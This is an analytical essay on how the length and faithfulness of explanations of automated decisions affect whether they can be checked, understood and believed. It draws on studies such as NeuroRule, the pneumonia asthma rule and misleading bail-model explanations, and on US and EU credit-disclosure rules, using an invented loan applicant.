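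$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log Q(Y\mid X)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[L|e_X| + 2\log(L|e_X|+1)\bigr] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[C(Y\mid X)\bigr] + c$$

$Q(Y\mid X)$ is the probability that the AI system assigns to the true output $Y$ for an input $X$, so the first term is small when the system performs well. The second term grows with the length of the explanation, which has $|e_X|$ characters of up to $L$ bits each. On the right, $C(Y\mid X)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output, the length of the shortest program that produces $Y$ from $X$. The constant $c$ is the same for every AI system.

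The inequality can be understood through file compression. A program that contains a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability of every output, and then needs only about $-\log Q(Y\mid X)$ more bits to pick out the right one. The explanation and those bits together describe $Y$, so they can't be much shorter than its shortest description. If the environment is complex and the system performs well, the explanation has to be long.

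An explanation is "completely faithful" here only if a fixed program can calculate the system's output probabilities from it to any precision. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work, so the theorem does not show how lowering faithfulness from 100% to 94% would affect an explanation's length. They treat shortness as necessary for interpretability, which seems fair for very long explanations. The weights of a language model with 7 billion parameters describe it completely, but even in compressed form they come to 28 billion bits, which would take about seven years to read day and night at the reading speed Suzuki and Wang estimate.

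The theorem implies little about a loan decision. The output is one word, and a program that prints "refuse" is short whatever the application contains, so the right-hand side is close to a constant. Treating 1,000 decisions as one long output changes little, because their complexity is at most about 1,000 bits, or some 140 characters of plain text, roughly the length of R1 and R2 written out. The theorem matters for systems that produce essays or images. Suzuki and Wang also concede that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of a real environment, so a lender can't use the theorem to find out whether its own data allow a short and faithful explanation.

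Rudin's case for simple models is consistent with the theorem, but Rudin argues that many important applications don't require the trade-off. If the readable rules make the decisions, they are completely faithful by definition, and the only possible loss is in performance. Rudin expects that loss to be small or zero for many problems with structured data. When a dataset is limited or noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. The three-rule model that matched COMPAS is an example. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset, and finding one may take a lot of computation and expertise.

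Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, looked for short rules on three medical datasets. Their program starts with 100 rule sets and recombines and mutates them over 200 generations, favoring those that best match a neural network's outputs. In a second experiment it also favored sets with fewer conditions. These are the results when the network had trained on the middle 80% of the data, with accuracy measured on similar patients it had not seen:

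| Dataset | Conditions without and with pressure to be short | Accuracy of the rules without and with it | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.6 → 1.5 | 94.7% → 94.7% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 132.4 → 7.0 | 90.0% → 89.3% | 88.8% |
| Diabetes | 102.9 → 5.8 | 72.0% → 72.4% | 74.9% |

The figures are averages over ten runs. Across three datasets and three ways of splitting them, the change in accuracy on similar patients ranged from a loss of 0.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.3. Most of the conditions in the long rule sets were therefore unnecessary. Counting conditions slightly understates how hard the short sets are to check, because a NeuroRule condition can multiply a feature, raise it to a power or compare it with another feature, all of which take more work to check than "debt ratio over 40%".

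These accuracies appear to be measured against the patients' true diagnoses, and the paper does not report fidelity separately. For breast cancer, the network diagnosed every one of those patients correctly, so the rules' accuracy of 94.7% is also their fidelity to the network. For diabetes, the accuracies are consistent with any fidelity from 47% to 97.5%.

The short breast cancer rules were right for 92.5% of patients with extreme values, whom the network had not been trained on, while the network was right for only 75.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues present this as a success. It is one if the rules are used to make diagnoses, but the rules fail as an explanation of the network, because the two must have disagreed on at least 16% of those patients. A hospital that used the network and gave out these rules to explain it would misdescribe the network in just the cases where it was least reliable.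 If the hospital used the rules instead, it would have better diagnoses for those patients and would no longer need to explain the network. The experiment therefore supports Rudin's advice to replace the black box more than it supports explaining one.

Kodavanti and colleagues also tried working without the original data, as an outside auditor might have to. They generated random patients and recorded the network's outputs. On similar patients, the resulting rules were about 1 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the rules from the first experiment.

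How far a supplier can shorten an explanation depends heavily on the dataset and the model. One or two conditions were enough to match the breast cancer network on about 95% of ordinary patients, whereas MUSE needed around ten conditions per rule for a rougher match to the depression network. The lender can test this for its own model by producing explanations of several lengths and measuring the fidelity of each, both overall and among refusals. In the invented example, the explanation can be cut from three rules to two without loss, but cutting it to one makes it wrong about what our applicant should do next.

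## How the length of an explanation affects whether people believe it

An explanation can also fail because its reader believes it without checking. Suppose our applicant's adviser receives a page of rules, thinks it looks thorough and tells her that the refusal must be right, without ever comparing the rules with her details. Making rules easier to check doesn't help a reader who feels no need to check them, and extra detail may be what convinces that reader.

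Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish believing a model from understanding it. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Their five experiments measured plausibility or factors that might influence it. Participants comparing rules were told that they did not have to check whether the rules were correct.

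### Choosing between a short rule and a long one

The researchers used software to produce pairs of rules that differed in length but covered similar numbers of cases. For example, one rule for spotting poisonous mushrooms has the single condition "foul odor" and matches 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data. Another has five conditions (a white veil, close gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring) and matches 2,192. Neither rule matches any edible mushrooms, so the longer one is no more reliable on these data.

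Paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada said which rule in each pair seemed more plausible, and how strongly they preferred it. In the table, a positive correlation means that people tended to prefer the longer rule, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation of length with preference |
|---|---|---|---|
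| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37* |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20* |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

People did not prefer shorter rules on any subject, but the evidence that they prefer longer ones is weaker. The highest correlation comes from only ten pairs of mushroom rules, and the significance test treats all 250 judgments as independent, so one or two unusual pairs could have had a large influence. The five experiments collected 2,958 judgments, but only the 1,002 in the table come from this basic comparison, and 902 of the others didn't compare rules.

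Fürnkranz and colleagues also clarify the 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, which reported a "negative correlation" that seemed to contradict how others cite it. The 100 students surveyed found larger models more understandable for data about labor, a subject they were expected to know, and smaller models more understandable for data about contact lenses. The later citations therefore seem right.

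Participants in the alien experiments disliked longer explanations, but they had to work through them, unlike people who only have to say whether a rule sounds right.

Extra detail may stop appealing beyond some point, even to people who aren't checking. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people in 2024 to rate explanations of credit-risk predictions, each mentioning one, two or three features. People rated the explanations with two features most understandable, but the share who found the explanations detailed enough rose with each added feature, from about 35% to 50% to 60%.

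The peak at two features combines results for three kinds of explanation, so it is not a general rule. Plain explanations, which listed the features behind a prediction, were rated more understandable with each added feature. Counterfactual explanations, which described a change that would reverse the prediction, got similar ratings at every length. More complicated explanations, which added an "even if" clause, were rated less understandable as they grew. The published percentages also conflict. Agreement is reported as over 80% for explanations with two features, but no higher than about 75% for any combination of type and length. These ratings are only opinions, since nobody had to use an explanation to check anything, and even an explanation with three features is very short.

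### Why an extra condition can sound convincing

One possible reason for preferring longer rules is the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% of people chose the second. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, for any two conditions $A$ and $B$,

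$$P(A \wedge B) \le P(A)$$

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well a description resembles Linda instead of how probable it is.

The same thing could happen with loan rules. Of the lender's last 1,000 applicants, 100 had a debt ratio over 40%, and 52 of those also had two or more missed payments. The rule "Debt ratio over 40% and two or more missed payments: refuse" therefore covers 52 people, while R2 covers all 100. But an adviser might think the longer rule accounts for more of the refusals, because it describes an unreliable borrower more fully.

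Preferring a longer rule can be reasonable, though. In Linda's case, people judge how likely the combination is. With a rule, they may be judging its precision, which is how likely the output is when all the conditions hold, and an extra condition can raise that. For our applicant, adding low income to missed payments raised the anchor's precision from 96% to 100%. Most of the paired rules in the experiment were about equally accurate, but the raters weren't told this, so some may have reasonably assumed that a more specific rule was more reliable.

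Fürnkranz and colleagues tested several other explanations, including that people misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" normally means both groups, not just the people who are both. Someone who reads "applicants with a stable job and no missed payments" this way would think that each added condition makes the rule cover more people. The researchers repeated the experiment with an extra screening test, in which raters had to notice that a rule's conditions could not all be true at once. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (correlation −0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (from 0.37 to 0.28).

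Misreading "and" may therefore explain part of the preference. But the test also changed who took part. The share of recruits who failed the opening quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the people who remained were probably more careful in general.

In another experiment, people saw how often each rule was right and how many films it was based on. One rule predicted that English-language films would get bad ratings, and was right for 518 of 995 films (52%). A longer version added the condition "released in 2010" and was right for 29 of 55 (53%). That difference is well within the margin of error, which is about 3 percentage points for the first rule and 13 for the second. People's preferences correlated weakly with the percentages (0.24) and showed no significant relationship with the number of films. Adding conditions often raises a rule's accuracy on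 past data while leaving fewer cases to support it, so readers who ignore the number of cases will tend to favor longer rules.

A single striking condition can also make people prefer a rule. The researchers had people rate how relevant each feature was to whether a mushroom is poisonous. Preference for a rule correlated positively with the relevance of its most relevant feature (0.27), but slightly negatively with the average relevance of its features (−0.11). A longer rule has more chances to include a feature that stands out. But weak additions can also make an explanation less convincing. In research on forensic evidence, people who saw weak evidence of guilt sometimes became less convinced that the accused was guilty.

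The participants in all five experiments were online workers judging subjects they were not expected to know well. A loan adviser might be less influenced by an explanation's length, although Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

### When a longer explanation deserves more belief

The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* points out that people can be right to find several arguments more convincing than one, since together they may make a stronger case. Extra length can therefore be a good reason to believe an explanation, depending on whether it adds further reasons or further conditions on the same reason.

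Suppose the adviser thinks that each of three facts in our applicant's file (her missed payments, income and debt ratio) has a 90% chance of being correct. Assume that the errors are independent and that any error would make the condition false. The chance that the refusal is justified then depends on how the lender combines the facts:

| Grounds for refusal | Conditions | Chance that the refusal holds up |
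|---|---|---|
| R2 alone | 1 | $0.9 = 90\%$ |
| One rule that requires all three facts | 3 | $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ |
| R1 and R2 as separate reasons | 3 | $1-(1-0.9^2)(1-0.9) \approx 98\%$ |

The last two explanations are equally long, but one makes the refusal easier to overturn and the other makes it harder. An adviser impressed only by length would find them equally convincing.

A fuller explanation can also teach people more about the system. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right* with 17 people who had no background in computer science. A program found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose up to eight songs for each participant. Participants tried to explain each choice aloud with the help of printed sheets.

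The researchers varied the soundness and completeness of the sheets. Soundness was how truthfully the sheets described the parts of the program they covered, so it resembles internal fidelity. The soundest version showed a sample of the real trees, while the least sound replaced all 100 trees with a single tree that tested one feature. Completeness was how much of the program the sheets covered. The most complete versions added a diagram of the whole process, the program's certainty and more of the similar listeners.

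People whose sheets were sound and complete had three of the four best scores for understanding the program. Those with sound but incomplete sheets did badly. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that this second group concentrated on the complicated trees and neglected everything else.

The scoring somewhat favored fuller explanations, because it subtracted incorrect statements from correct ones and people with more to read had more to repeat. But people with the most complete sheets also made fewer errors, naming an average of 4.6 features that the program did not use, compared with 6.3 for the others.

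People with complete explanations didn't believe everything they read. The three lowest trust ratings came from people whose sheets were complete but oversimplified, one of whom couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up as the reason. This is encouraging, but these people had to account for each song in sessions of up to two hours, and someone who glances at a refusal letter may not notice that its rules are too crude. The groups had only four or five people each, so the study is more useful for suggesting ideas than for estimating how much completeness helps.

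### More detail and more agreement

*The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) examines how people use a fuller explanation when the system may be wrong. Seven clinicians who were not specialists in balance disorders each considered up to eight invented patients. They entered each patient's details into a program, which suggested a diagnosis, and then decided whether to accept it. About half of the suggestions were wrong, and the researchers had warned the clinicians that the program could make mistakes.

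Four clinicians saw a full list of the medical history, symptoms and examination results behind each diagnosis. The other three saw only the examination results. Adding up the individual results gives these totals:

| | Full list | Examination results only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct diagnosis | 12 of 13 | 9 of 12 |
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Made the right decision overall | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |

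Clinicians who saw the full list agreed with the program more often. They rejected fewer of its correct diagnoses but accepted more of its wrong ones, so their decisions were no better overall. Trust rose for three of the four clinicians who saw the full list, compared with one of the three who saw the shorter list.

Because the study had so few people, one or two different clinicians could have changed the result, and Bussone and colleagues did no statistical tests. Two of the clinicians with the full list and one with the shorter list accepted every suggestion. Still, the interviews suggest how the full list persuaded people. One clinician concluded, "I guess this thing knows more than me," and another took the list as proof that the program was matching the patient's details with medical knowledge.

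The list gave little reason to think so, because it repeated facts the clinicians had just typed in without showing how those facts led to the diagnosis. Like the shortened trace that left out R1 and R2, it gave the reader no way to check that the conclusion followed.

Shortening the list caused a different problem. Clinicians who saw only examination results assumed that the program ignored the patient's history, and some relied on their own judgment when the program was right. Length is also not the only cause of misplaced trust. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023), which also concerns clinical decisions, reports that providing explanations in general can lead people to rely too much on a system's recommendations. Bussone's study had no group without an explanation, so it can't separate the effect of receiving an explanation from the effect of its length.

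### Believing more than the explanation contains

The clinician who saw a list of facts and inferred a link to medical research had filled a gap in the explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested how often people do this. They showed 200 people in Britain four kinds of explanation of models that predict disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle only the first.

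One kind was a counterfactual explanation, which for our applicant might read, "If your debt ratio were 40% and your income 30,000, you would have been approved." She can't tell from this whether debt and income are the two most important factors in the lender's model, though she might naturally assume they are.

| Explanation | Right about what it contained |
|---|---|
| Chart of how predictions change with two features | 85% |
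| Chart of how important each feature is | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself (a decision tree or an equation) | 50% |

People did much worse on statements they could not settle. They recognized that they could not settle them 39% of the time for counterfactual explanations, and the published regression coefficients imply only about 20% to 27% for the other three. Guessing at random among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time. People may have done poorly partly because they expect a quiz question to have a definite answer. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been more tempting than others.

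Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret. The two charts fit this pattern, but four kinds of explanation are too few to establish it, and the study compared kinds of explanation rather than lengths. It does show that people can over-interpret an explanation even when it includes the complete model. People who saw a whole decision tree tended to assume that the first feature it tested was the most important, which is not necessarily true. A reader of the lender's tree could make the same mistake about debt ratio, which comes first only because of how the lender arranged the questions.

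Participants' confidence did not reliably show whether they were right. When the explanation contained the answer, people who got it right were more confident than those who got it wrong. When it didn't, people using the feature-importance chart or the model itself were significantly more confident if they wrongly thought they could infer an answer than if they realized they couldn't. An adviser who sounds sure about what the lender's rules imply may therefore be relying on something that isn't in the rules.

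## Judging whether the decision was reasonable

An adviser who reads the lender's rules correctly still has to decide whether missed payments, a low income and a high debt ratio were acceptable grounds for refusing our applicant. Most of the knowledge needed to judge this comes from outside the rules. The best-known example of someone using such knowledge to catch a bad rule comes from medicine.

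### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate program learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was

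$$\text{HasAsthma}(x) \Rightarrow \text{LowerRisk}(x)$$

According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) remarks in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that nobody needs a medical background to question it. The team asked the doctors on the project, who thought the pattern was probably real. Because doctors consider asthma a serious risk, hospitals admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. The patients probably also noticed breathing trouble early and sought help sooner. Together, these factors brought their death rate below average.

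The rule was therefore true of past patients but dangerous for the project's purpose, because a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that made it true. Whether a rule is reasonable depends on its use. Caruana points out that an insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual treatment, could reasonably use the same pattern to set prices.

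The rule was easier to check because it was short. It had one condition and one output, so its direction was obvious and anyone could compare it with a single medical fact. If the program had instead learned "asthma, under 60, normal blood pressure and no cancer: lower risk", a doctor might have accepted the rule without noticing that asthma should raise the risk, because the other three conditions are all believable reasons for a low risk.

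Even with the short rule, the team needed to know things the rule didn't include: that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, how hospitals had treated the patients in the data, and what the predictions were for. Knowing how staff recorded the data can matter too. In one of the project's datasets, most patients had a recorded blood urea level of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found that these patients had a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. A rule that predicted lower risk for a urea level of zero would therefore be sensible, though it would look absurd to someone who didn't know what the zero meant.

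The rules were a separate model of the same data, not an explanation of the neural network, and the team inferred that the network must have learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct that pattern in the network, but decided not to use the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression, where they could fix the problem by changing the weight on asthma.

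Their caution was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 patients from one of the original datasets. Its graphs, which show how each feature affects risk, revealed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier and more intensive care. The original project had not recognized either pattern, and Caruana recalls that the rule learner produced no rule about chest pain. A doctor who deleted the asthma rule and approved the others would have missed the chest pain pattern, because people can judge only the grounds that an explanation includes.

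### A bail model that used race

The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted what people expected. A problem is harder to find when the rules look as they should but the model relies on something else. Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately created this situation by removing race and gender from the conditions their software could use in an explanation.

The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model for bail decisions should use. Race and gender were the students' top choices to leave out, while previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court were their top choices to include. The researchers then trained a model on records of about 32,000 defendants, using race and gender but leaving out the jail and court features. The model was itself a decision set, and one of its rules labeled African American men who did not pay rent as "risky".

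The researchers treated this model as a black box and produced three explanations that imitated its outputs. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, with a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court record | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
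|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups were judging the same model. The fidelity figures gave no warning, because the three explanations were almost equally faithful.

The groups were small. The reported percentages, and the statement that trust was 9.8 times higher with the third explanation than with the real rules, best fit 1 of 11, 7 of 10, 1 of 10 and 8 of 9 students trusting the model. These inferred counts add up to 40, one fewer than took part. In a group of ten, an observed 70% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the study can't show whether mentioning the jail and court record raised trust further. But by these counts, only 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender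 in the rules trusted the model, compared with 15 of the 19 who didn't see them, and chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

The students had recently helped to decide which features were unacceptable, so they probably knew what to look for. This didn't help those who saw the first or third explanation, because neither mentioned any of those features.

### How perfect fidelity can hide a feature

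Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can match a model on every case and still conceal what the model uses. Their proof needs only two inputs. Let $x_1$ be a feature that people want the model to use and $x_2$ one that they want it to ignore. Suppose that $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution and that the two always have the same value in the population:

$$x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad x_2 = x_1$$

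The black box $B$ uses only the forbidden feature, and the explanation $E$ mentions only the acceptable one:

$$B(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_2 \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad E(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Let $L(E,B)$ be the share of cases in which the two give different outputs. They differ only if one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is negative and the other is not, which never happens, so

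$$L(E,B) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Fid}(E,B) = 1 - L(E,B) = 1$$

A lender's network might refuse all applicants from a northern district, based only on their address. If all of those applicants have debt ratios over 40%, and nobody else does, R2 explains the network with perfect fidelity. But an applicant who reduced her debts and applied again from the same address would still be refused, which would show that R2 was not the reason for the first refusal.

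Two features rarely match perfectly, so a second theorem covers cases where they nearly do. If two models disagree on a case, any third model must disagree with at least one of them. For any models $F$, $G$ and $H$, therefore,

$$L(F,G) \le L(F,H) + L(H,G)$$

Let $B_+$ be the best substitute for the black box that avoids the forbidden features, and let $\epsilon_R$ be the share of cases in which it disagrees with $B$. Let $E$ be the best explanation of $B$ when any feature is allowed, and $E_+$ the best explanation of $B_+$ that avoids the forbidden features. Finally, let $\epsilon_A$ be the fidelity that $E_+$ loses, as an explanation of $B_+$, because of that restriction. Applying the inequality twice gives

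$$L(E_+,B) \;\le\; L(E_+,B_+) + \epsilon_R \;\le\; L(E,B_+) + \epsilon_A + \epsilon_R \;\le\; L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

Suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with a model on 2% of cases, a substitute without race disagrees with the model on 3%, and the restriction adds another 1% of disagreement. An explanation that never mentions race can then disagree with the model on at most $2 + 2\times 3 + 1 = 9\%$ of cases, so its fidelity is at least 91%. The better the other features substitute for race, the smaller $\epsilon_R$ is and the more faithful the misleading explanation can be.

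The first proof also suggests how to catch such an explanation. Fidelity is measured only on the kinds of cases in the data, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree. Someone who can query the model could enter a case where they don't, such as $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. The black box would output 0 and the explanation 1. For a bail model, this means entering the same defendant twice and changing only the race. The test works if the model takes race as an input, but if the model relies instead on a postcode that closely tracks race, changing the race will make no difference.

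Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a simpler remedy with the six students who had not taken part in the main experiment, letting them explore the model with MUSE, the program that produces two-level decision sets. A student could ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and get rules grouped by race. Only one of the six trusted the model, close to the share among students who saw the real rules. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, since the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The remedy also works only if the reader thinks to ask about race and the supplier includes it among the features available to query.

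The misled students' mistake is less obvious. The third explanation agrees with the model on 98% of cases, so a court that used this explanation as its model would have labeled almost the same defendants risky without considering race. A student who objected only to the use of race could consistently reject the original model and accept this one, but a student who objected to how many African American defendants the model labeled risky would probably have to reject both. The second student needs the results for each group, which none of the four sets of rules includes.

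Deleting race from the data would not remove the problem if other features can act as proxies for race. Caruana advises keeping features such as asthma or race in the data and using a readable model, so that people can see what the model has learned from them and correct it.

### Whether rules help with a single decision

Fok and Weld are more pessimistic about what explanations can do. They consider a person who makes a decision after getting an AI system's recommendation. They argue that an explanation helps the two together do better than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the recommendation is correct.

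In their maze example, if the program reports only that there is a way out, a person must either trust that answer or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, the person needs to solve the maze only when the path is wrong. Finding a path may take a long search, but checking one takes time proportional to its length. A path that runs into a wall doesn't prove the program's answer wrong, since there may be another way out.

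Such explanations can make even a bad adviser useful. Fok and Weld imagine a program that classifies images correctly only 10% of the time but gives explanations that always show whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would accept the program's correct answers and handle the others personally, so the expected accuracy of the two together is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$$

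A small change to the task can remove the benefit. Suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. A path to the recommended exit no longer shows that the recommendation is correct, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. It probably would, but the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest one to its exit.

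To support the argument, they list 29 results from earlier studies:

| Could people use the explanation to check the answer? | Did people and AI together beat both alone? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but they also did so without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The pattern has no exceptions, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, and a different judge might have classified some differently. The type of task could also explain part of the pattern. All five successes involved mazes or answering questions, where there is a definite answer to find, while the failures include predicting reoffending and loan repayment, where nobody knows the answer at the time. Fok and Weld don't label any of the 29 explanations as rule-based, but their conclusion should still apply to loan rules, which can't separate two identical applicants when only one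 of them repays.

Fok and Weld's argument is about whether single decisions are correct. They set aside other uses, such as auditing and debugging a model, and think explanations may be better suited to those. For example, a doctor could not use the asthma rule to tell whether a particular patient would survive, but the rule gave the team a good reason not to use the neural network.

Judging whether a decision was reasonable also requires an explanation that gives the real grounds for it. Our applicant could confirm her debt ratio even if the lender had refused her because of her postcode. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision. That is right for the maze, where a valid path leads out no matter how the program found it, but not for the loan refusal.

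People who read the rules can also detect bad grounds for a decision more reliably than they can confirm good ones. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung cancer diagnosis program that highlights a mark outside the lung, which should make any doctor suspicious. A highlight inside the lung would be much weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right. Similarly, the law students who saw race in the rules had a sound reason to reject the model, but finding no mention of race did not give the other students a sound reason to accept it.

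### Rules that people can read but not justify

An adviser may have the lender's real rules and still be unable to say whether they are reasonable. R1 is clear, but it includes no reason for counting missed payments only against people who earn under 30,000. The lender may have found that higher earners usually catch up, or it may have copied the threshold from an old marketing plan.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish models that are inscrutable, because people can't grasp how they work, from models that are nonintuitive, because people can't see why the rules are what they are. Making a model readable solves only the first problem. To judge whether the rules are justified, they argue, people also need an account of how the developers built the model, including the choices they made.

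The asthma case supports them. The doctors could explain the rule because they knew how hospitals had treated the patients in the data. A reader without that knowledge could have seen that the rule was strange, but would not have known whether it was a mistake, a medical discovery or the result of good treatment.

### What American lenders must disclose

Laws on credit decisions have to settle how much explanation an applicant should get. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to tell rejected applicants either the specific reasons or that they have a right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*.

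A lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's commentary does not fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB advises that a list of more than four is unlikely to help the person refused. It cites no evidence in the commentary for the number four.

The reasons must also accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If a factor triggers an automatic refusal, as a debt ratio over 40% does here, the lender must disclose it. If a lender's network refused people because of their postcodes, the lender would not comply by giving the debt ratio from a surrogate as the reason, even if the surrogate had 98% fidelity.

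However, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, a notice may read "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Selbst and Barocas describe this situation, in which people get the real grounds without a justification.

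For our applicant, a notice listing "missed payments", "income" and "debt ratio" would probably be enough, because it gives fewer than four reasons and omits nothing that mattered. But it does not give her the thresholds or show that the debt ratio alone was sufficient for refusal, so she can't check whether the refusal follows from the lender's policy or work out what to change.

In April 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B through *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The amendments affect which grounds a lender may use but leave the duty to give reasons unchanged. They remove the "effects test", under which a neutral criterion could be unlawful if it disadvantaged one group much more than others and the lender could not justify it. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it serves as a proxy for a characteristic such as race and the lender designed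 or applied it intending to favor or disadvantage people on that basis.

Opponents of the change told the CFPB that the effects test was an important way to find discrimination, particularly as lenders adopt more complex AI. The CFPB mainly argues that the underlying statute does not mention effects. It also worries that fear of liability could lead lenders to take race into account when designing their policies.

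According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the amendments took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations are challenging them in court but did not ask the judge to suspend them during the case. The court's schedule for written arguments runs until January 12, 2027.

Suppose R1 causes one ethnic group to be refused twice as often as another. For the effects test, the adviser would have needed the refusal rates for each group and the lender's justification for R1. The amended regulation instead requires evidence of what the lender intended, but R1 to R3 contain neither this evidence nor the information needed for the effects test.

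### What European lenders must explain

European law requires more information about how a decision is made. The main case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the company had arrived at her score, it told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

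An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this was not enough. A second court then had to determine what would be, and appointed an expert. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records, the expert thought that the customer needed at least:

- the personal data that the company had used for each factor
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that she had received for each factor
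- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

To let her verify this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court agreed that she could not verify the company's explanation without the minimum information the expert had specified.

The Court of Justice set a different standard in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. Just handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. According to datenschutz notizen, a German website on data protection,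 a detailed description of every step is not sufficient either.

The ruling also requires a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A country may not make a general rule that denies access to trade secrets. The decision binds other national courts that face the same question.

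The expert and the Court of Justice were trying to help the customer with different tasks. With the formula and her values, she could recalculate her score, which is a consistency check, but she might not understand why it was low. A short explanation is easier to understand and act on, but harder to verify. For our applicant, the difference would look like this:

| What the lender sends | Whether the refusal follows from the policy | What would change it | Whether the grounds are acceptable |
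|---|---|---|---|
| "Missed payments, income, debt ratio" | She can't tell | She can't tell | She can object to a factor, but not to a threshold |
| R1 and R2 in plain words, with the changes that would lead to approval | She can check it in a minute or two | She can read it | She can also object to the thresholds |
| A long scoring formula with all her values | She can check it by recalculating | She has to try different values | She can see each weight, but may not understand their combined effect |

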